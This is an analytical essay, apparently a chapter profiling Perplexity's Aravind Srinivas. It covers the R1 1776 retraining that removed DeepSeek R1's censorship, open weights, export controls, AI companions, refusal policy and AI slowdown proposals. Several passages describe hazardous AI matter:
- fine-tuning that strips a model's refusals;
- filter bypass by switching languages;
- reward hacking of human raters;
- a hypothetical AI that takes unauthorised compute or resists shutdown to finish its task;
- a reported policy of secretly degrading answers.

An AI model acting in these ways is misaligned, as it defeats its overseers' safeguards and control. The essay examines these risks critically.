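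Perplexity soon offered R1 to its own users, running it on servers outside China. With a closed Chinese model, their questions would have had to go to the company that owned it. But R1 had learned to avoid subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, and running it elsewhere didn't change that. Within about a month, Perplexity released a modified version named R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

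*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a report on DeepLearning.AI's website, describes how Perplexity trained *R1 1776*, which the model card leaves out. Experts listed around 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text on those topics in several languages and used it to collect 40,000 prompts, leaving out any with personal information. The team then produced a factual answer to each prompt, with a chain of reasoning in R1's usual style, and trained R1 on these prompts and answers.

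Perplexity tested the result on more than 1,000 questions in several languages, with human and AI judges rating whether each answer was evasive or censored. They rated none of R1 1776's or GPT-4o's answers as censored, compared with about 85% of the original R1's and 5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The new training also seems not to have affected R1's other abilities. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 mathematics competition problems, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and the original 80.96%, a gap of about a third of one problem.

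These are Perplexity's own tests, and outside researchers got mixed results. *R1dacted* (2025) supports the main claim, since R1 1776 showed no censorship on any of that study's questions. However, two language models used as judges rated only about 42% and 38% of its answers as factually accurate. Those ratings may contain errors too, but a model that no longer refuses to answer won't necessarily answer accurately.

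The China Media Project (2025) tried the free version that March and found it more nuanced in English but mostly unchanged in Chinese. Its Chinese answers still included the claims that Taiwan had belonged to China "since ancient times" and that the government had done an excellent job on human rights in Xinjiang. Perplexity may have missed this because it tested for evasive answers, and these state the government's position directly.

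*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports a stranger fault in a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. Before deploying a model, companies often compress it by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. At full precision, the smaller R1 1776 answered questions on all ten groups of topics that the researchers compared. After compression to 8 bits, it refused questions on all ten. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, it replied that it couldn't answer. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service for developers was running the compressed version, which was more heavily censored than the one Perplexity had evaluated.

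This is the best example of Srinivas's argument working as he said it would. Because outsiders had the weights, they could run both versions and compare them, and they found a fault that Perplexity's own evaluation had missed. Their advice to test a model in the exact form people will use is just as useful to companies with closed models. The fault also shows that training meant to repair a model may cover up an old behaviour without removing it, and that an apparently harmless change can bring it back.

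But R1 1776 also weakens the reply Srinivas had given Fridman eight months earlier, that people would build the right guardrails. He didn't explain what would stop an owner from removing a guardrail inside an open model. DeepSeek had trained R1 to refuse certain questions, and Perplexity trained it to answer them, with only 40,000 examples and almost no loss of ability. The method doesn't depend on the refusals being political, so someone else with the weights could use it on a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack.

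A developer can try to make such changes less useful by leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. That is a better defence than teaching the model to refuse, because the model has less dangerous knowledge for anyone to extract. It is harder to do this for hacking, because attackers and good programmers need much the same knowledge.

### More players, mostly Chinese

Srinivas has got the wider competition he hoped for, but Meta is not leading it. The best open models now come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest closed ones. Fortune (2026) reports that developers and businesses around the world are adopting the Chinese models, partly because they perform well on limited hardware, and that Airbnb's customer-service chatbot runs on Alibaba's Qwen. 20VC's *Arena CEO*, a 2026 interview with the head of a company that ranks models, lists among its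 topics why America's open-source community has "lagged so badly behind China".

This makes the censorship Perplexity tried to remove from R1 a more important problem. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reported that in an August 2026 audit, NewsGuard tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten false claims promoted by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts, and the chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time. A business that downloads a Chinese model can retrain it, but it first has to know what to look for, and R1 1776 shows that even a company trying to remove the censorship can miss a good deal of it.

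Srinivas didn't think countries should rely on downloading other people's models. In January 2025 he wrote on X that India had fallen into a trap he knew from running Perplexity, which was to assume that training models would cost too much. He wanted India to train globally competitive models instead of only reusing open ones, and he offered to help anyone determined enough to do it and release the weights. By September he thought it "almost impossible" for a new company to build competitive models. India could perhaps pay for what a startup could not, but in January he had presented the cost as a misconception, and by September it was his main reason for not competing.

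DeepSeek also shaped his view of American export controls, which restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips. "Necessity is the mother of invention," he told CNBC in January 2025, arguing that DeepSeek had built a more efficient model because it had to work around the limits. 20VC claimed in the title of his June 2026 interview that the controls had helped China, but in the list of topics it only asked whether they "accidentally made China stronger". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly argued the opposite, that democracies need the controls to stay at the forefront of AI.

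Scarce chips may well have pushed DeepSeek's engineers to be inventive. It is less clear that this helped China catch up, because DeepSeek gave its model away and published much of how it worked. If a new technique halves the computing power needed to train a model, a Chinese company can do twice as much with its chips, but an American rival with five times as many chips can use the same technique and keep its fivefold lead in capacity. The controls would help China more if they led it to build a chip industry it would not otherwise have had, but that is a different argument from the one about DeepSeek's efficiency.

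### Konwinski's research commons

Andy Konwinski, who co-founded Perplexity with Srinivas and also co-founded the data company Databricks, has made a more careful case for openness. According to Heath (2026), in *The fight to keep AI research in the open*, he is spending $100 million of his own money through the Laude Institute to keep AI research open, and has called the industry's current direction "feudalism with better branding". His reasoning differs somewhat from Srinivas's.

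In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he understands why this makes some people want to centralise access. But he objects that a handful of private companies then decide who may work on the most advanced AI and what they may study. He rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, in which scientists from many institutions would share computing power and access to leading models.

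Like Srinivas, he thinks more people should be looking for problems. "Safety is error correction," he writes, and he points to medicine and aviation, where people could challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. But aviation became safer because investigators could examine crashes and aircraft designs, which didn't require giving everyone an aircraft. A commons could likewise let thousands of researchers study a model's weights without letting everyone else download them. Srinivas conflates letting more people examine a model with letting everyone download it. The first step of his argument is that more people should examine a dangerous system, and controlled access for researchers would be enough for that.

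Controlled access also has a weakness, which Konwinski illustrates with Anthropic. In mid-2026 the company drew criticism for a policy that let its product secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy, but a researcher who studies a model through its owner's service, rather than from a copy of the weights, has to trust that the owner isn't changing what they see. A commons would solve this problem only if it held the weights itself. Konwinski concedes that it could not match the largest companies' budgets, so it would probably still need their permission for the most capable models. He also doesn't say who would decide which researchers to admit, or whether the commons would publish the weights of the models it trained.

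## Does he think advanced AI is dangerous?

Srinivas fears that a few people will gain too much power by paying for answers from advanced AI that nobody else can afford. He worries less about whether people can control AI, and considers it unlikely to take over the world. He also distrusts AI companions and has refused to build them.

### Rogue AI

A misaligned AI pursues something other than what its developers or users want. Near the end of the early 2023 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz described how training might produce one. Developers were using human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to get high ratings. But people make predictable mistakes, and a capable model could learn to exploit them by giving the answer that pleases the rater instead of the true one. Researchers couldn't yet detect this by looking inside a model, so they might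 lose control of their systems.

Srinivas replied that human raters might soon matter much less. He pointed to constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which developers write a set of principles and a model evaluates answers against them. He expected companies to agree on the principles, after which "everything else will just run on autopilot". He then dismissed a different scenario, in which corrupt people try to take control of the system and end up creating a misaligned AGI that takes over the world.

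This doesn't answer Labenz's concern, because his scenario doesn't require anyone to be corrupt. Constitutional AI changes who gives the ratings, but the model still learns to get high ones, and an AI judge may have its own weaknesses. Labenz had worked in finance before the 2008 crash, and the idea reminded him of mortgage securities that bankers had thought were safe because they dispersed the risk. He worried that the industry was "moving very quickly to delegate AI safety to AI", but then changed the subject, so Srinivas never responded. A year later, Srinivas doubted that copies of a model could create a useful training signal from nothing. Written principles add information from outside the model, but a judge that misreads one will make the same mistake with every answer it rates.

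In June 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "we don't need to really worry" about AI going rogue. He gave no argument, but his other remarks suggest that an AI that only works on what people ask for would have no reason to seize power. He had been describing an AI that someone sends off to design a cancer drug, and had said earlier that people would still be the ones asking AI to explore things.

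But an AI can also do harm while pursuing a goal that someone gave it. Suppose the one designing the cancer drug runs short of computing power, or its operators plan to stop it before it has finished. A system trained only to succeed might take more computing power without permission or try to prevent the shutdown, because either would help it complete the job. Many other ambitious tasks would create the same incentives, even though nobody had asked for anything harmful.

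Srinivas can still reasonably call a takeover unlikely. An AI would need to be able to carry out such a plan against people trying to stop it, and developers can train it to respect limits and accept being shut down. But that training may not work. Labenz argued that a model might learn to please its raters without becoming trustworthy. Having people choose an AI's tasks is not enough to rule out a takeover.

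### The $100 million job

Immediately after dismissing rogue AI, Srinivas told Fridman he was more concerned that access to computing power would concentrate power in a few individuals. His first example was a $10 million job in which an AI works out how to use AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, to make a drug that cures cancer. His second was a $100 million job that produces the transformer, which he valued at a trillion dollars. He said only some rich individuals and "really well-capitalized companies" could pay for that, and he agreed when Fridman added nations.

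A trillion dollars is 10,000 times $100 million, so a buyer would break even on average if only one such job in 10,000 succeeded. If the chance of success is 5%, someone with exactly $100 million can try once and will probably lose everything. A company with $2 billion can try 20 times and, if the attempts are independent, has about a 64% chance of at least one success. It can then spend the proceeds on more questions. The rich buyer's advantage is therefore being able to afford repeated failures, as well as being able to afford an attempt at all. Perplexity's venture round at the time of the first Cognitive Revolution interview was $15 million, less than a sixth of the cost of one attempt.

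Srinivas's worry makes most sense if nobody can judge the odds in advance, or if the buyer can't keep most of the gains. Otherwise, investors ought to be eager to lend $100 million to anyone with a good question, because a 5% chance of a trillion dollars is worth $50 billion on average. The second problem arose with the transformer, which Google's researchers published and OpenAI used to build the GPT models that now compete with Google. Someone who had paid $100 million for the idea would have good reason to keep it secret, and that would concentrate power further.

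Srinivas's worry about inequality depends on whether more computing power keeps producing better answers. If it does, the rich can always buy better answers than everyone else, even as prices fall. If answers stop improving, many more people will eventually be able to afford the best ones as computing gets cheaper. He expected more computing power to improve answers and prices to fall, but he didn't discuss which would matter more.

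When Fridman suggested that the concern was who controls the computing power, Srinivas replied, "Or rather who's even able to afford it?" He reasoned that the controller might just be a cloud provider. But he set control aside too quickly, because a customer with plenty of money could still lose access. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's.

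### Earning the right to shape AGI

In early 2023 he was much more relaxed about a few people having so much influence. Labenz asked whether he trusted OpenAI to make the critical decisions on the way to AGI. Srinivas said OpenAI had earned more credit than any other organisation through its progress, and that Sam Altman, its chief executive, was "probably the best CEO in the world right now" for this work. He had read that Altman owned no stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm, and took this as a sign of good incentives.

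He had less patience with people who complained that AGI was dangerous. He said they were going to "benefit tremendously from it" and that anyone concerned about it "should earn the right to control it too". Srinivas thought Elon Musk was starting his own lab because complaining would not get him a say.

Srinivas had worked at OpenAI, and Perplexity depended on its models, so he was not a neutral judge. His reply to the critics also assumes that AGI will go well. They would benefit if it did, but they worry that it won't. His rule about earning influence gives no say to the many people who will have to live with AGI but can't build it. He said in 2024 that very few people could pay for the most powerful uses of AI. His rule would give the right to shape AGI mostly to people with a lot of computing power, which is the kind of concentration he was warning Fridman about.

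In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman on a Friday and rehired him within the week, as Parekh recounts. The directors had said he was not consistently candid with them, but most of the staff threatened to leave if he didn't return. The episode shows that a leader without shares can still be very hard to remove, so good incentives on paper are a poor substitute for a board that can enforce its decisions. It doesn't prove that Srinivas was wrong to trust Altman's judgement. By June 2024, though, Srinivas was hoping for more players than "two or three companies", which suggests he no longer wanted to rely so heavily on one leader.

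### AI companions

Srinivas was more alarmed by AI that offers affection. When Fridman asked about romance between people and machines, Srinivas said it was possible and mentioned Replika and Character.AI, which let users talk to artificial characters. He considered loneliness a major problem but didn't want this to be the solution. "It feels dangerous to me," he said, because people can get "short-term dopamine hits" from something that only appears to care about them.

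Srinivas had turned down the chance to make money from AI companions. Some investors told him he should build an AI girlfriend or boyfriend, because hallucination was a bug in Perplexity's product but would be a feature in a companion. Perplexity's design already reflected his view. Many users wanted a chatbot in its first months, but Srinivas thought people would only want to chat with a search engine to ask follow-up questions. "It's not a person," he told Labenz. The company added follow-up questions and deliberately left out chat bubbles.

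Fridman objected that an AI could be a good friend, one that helps a person flourish over a lifetime. Srinivas preferred a coach, "constantly listening", that works out what someone wants from life and guides them towards it. The two ideas differ less than he suggested, because a coach that listens all day and earns its user's respect will also appear to care. If the problem with AI companions is false affection, a coach would have the same problem. His idea is more convincing if the problem is that companions reward people for staying in the conversation. A company could then judge a coach by whether its users' lives improve, although the company would be tempted to count the hours they spend with the coach instead.

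Perplexity has moved some way towards such an assistant. In his November 2025 talk at the Polsky Center, Srinivas described how Perplexity's browser, Comet, can draw on a user's email, calendar and daily work and act somewhat like a second brain. Perplexity's own research found that people ask 6 to 18 times more questions when the AI is inside their browser. He hopes this frees them to be curious, but one can't tell from the number of questions whether they are learning more or just relying on the assistant more.

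His warning about AI companions looks justified, at least for children. Character.AI has since faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its chatbots. The lawsuits don't prove that the chatbots caused the deaths, but they involve the kind of attachment he was worried about.

### What should Perplexity refuse to answer?

In early 2023 Perplexity blocked questions about how to commit suicide. Srinivas told Labenz that the company used classifiers to catch misuse and had its own set of test questions that it wanted to be sure to get right. He admitted that people could get past a block by asking in another language, or even inventing one that resembled an existing language. His priority was to stop people who asked for something harmful in the most obvious way. He said it was "kind of okay" if someone set out to break the product and succeeded, because the company could fix the weakness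 over time.

This is a sensible approach to questions about suicide, since a person in crisis will probably ask plainly. It works less well for someone who wants to hurt other people and has reason to try another wording. Labenz also asked whether Perplexity should explain how to make methamphetamine, and Srinivas didn't give a clear answer. He wondered aloud whether a trusted information service should ever avoid telling the truth, and said "Maybe."

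He was more permissive in The Logan Bartlett Show's *Perplexity CEO*. According to the show's summary, he supports answering even questions about harming oneself or others directly, with disclaimers and some guidance towards wise choices. He argues that motivated people will find the information anyway, that they may have a good use for it, and that Perplexity's scholarly character discourages such questions. This seems hard to reconcile with the block on suicide questions.

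The argument is somewhat persuasive for a search product, which mostly repeats what is already on the web. A nurse or a novelist may need a frank answer about poisons. But Srinivas also told Fridman that he had learned as much from an hour with Perplexity as he would have from a month of talking to experts. If Perplexity saves him that much time, it can do the same for someone planning an attack. Suicidal crises also often pass, so even delaying someone may save a life.

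In 2023 Srinivas hoped companies would come to share safety filters and "a common set of standards", and he agreed when Labenz suggested that he would be eager to adopt them. He thought an organisation that worked only on safety would probably do it better than a company with other work to do. A common standard would have to settle whether to answer questions about self-harm, and his own statements on that conflict.

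### Slowing down

Srinivas has said little about what governments should do, and common standards are not necessarily laws. When Labenz asked him in 2023 whether it was time for governments to get involved, he talked about Altman and never returned to the question. While talking with Fridman, he began a sentence about regulation but didn't finish it. His dismissal of worries about model weights suggests he would rather regulate how people use AI, but he didn't propose a rule.

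In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed (CNA, 2026, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*). Parekh adds that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also backed the idea, while Jensen Huang of NVIDIA opposed it.

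Srinivas does not appear to have taken a public side in the September debate. Nobody needed his agreement, because Perplexity mostly builds on other companies' models. His commercial interests don't show what he thinks either, because a slowdown would delay the better models his products use but also give cheap open models time to catch up.

But Srinivas said in 2023 that people concerned about AGI should earn the right to shape it, which bears on the debate. The employees who signed the letter work for companies that build these systems, Musk now owns an AI company, and Altman was the leader Srinivas trusted most. By his standard, they have earned a hearing, and he can't dismiss them as outsiders who only complain. He could still doubt their sincerity. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reported the US vice-president's remark but added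 that nobody seemed willing to slow down.

Amodei has since made a narrower proposal. He wants a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Srinivas told Fridman in 2024 that running recursive self-improvement at scale "could be pretty interesting", but at the time he thought nobody was close to doing it.
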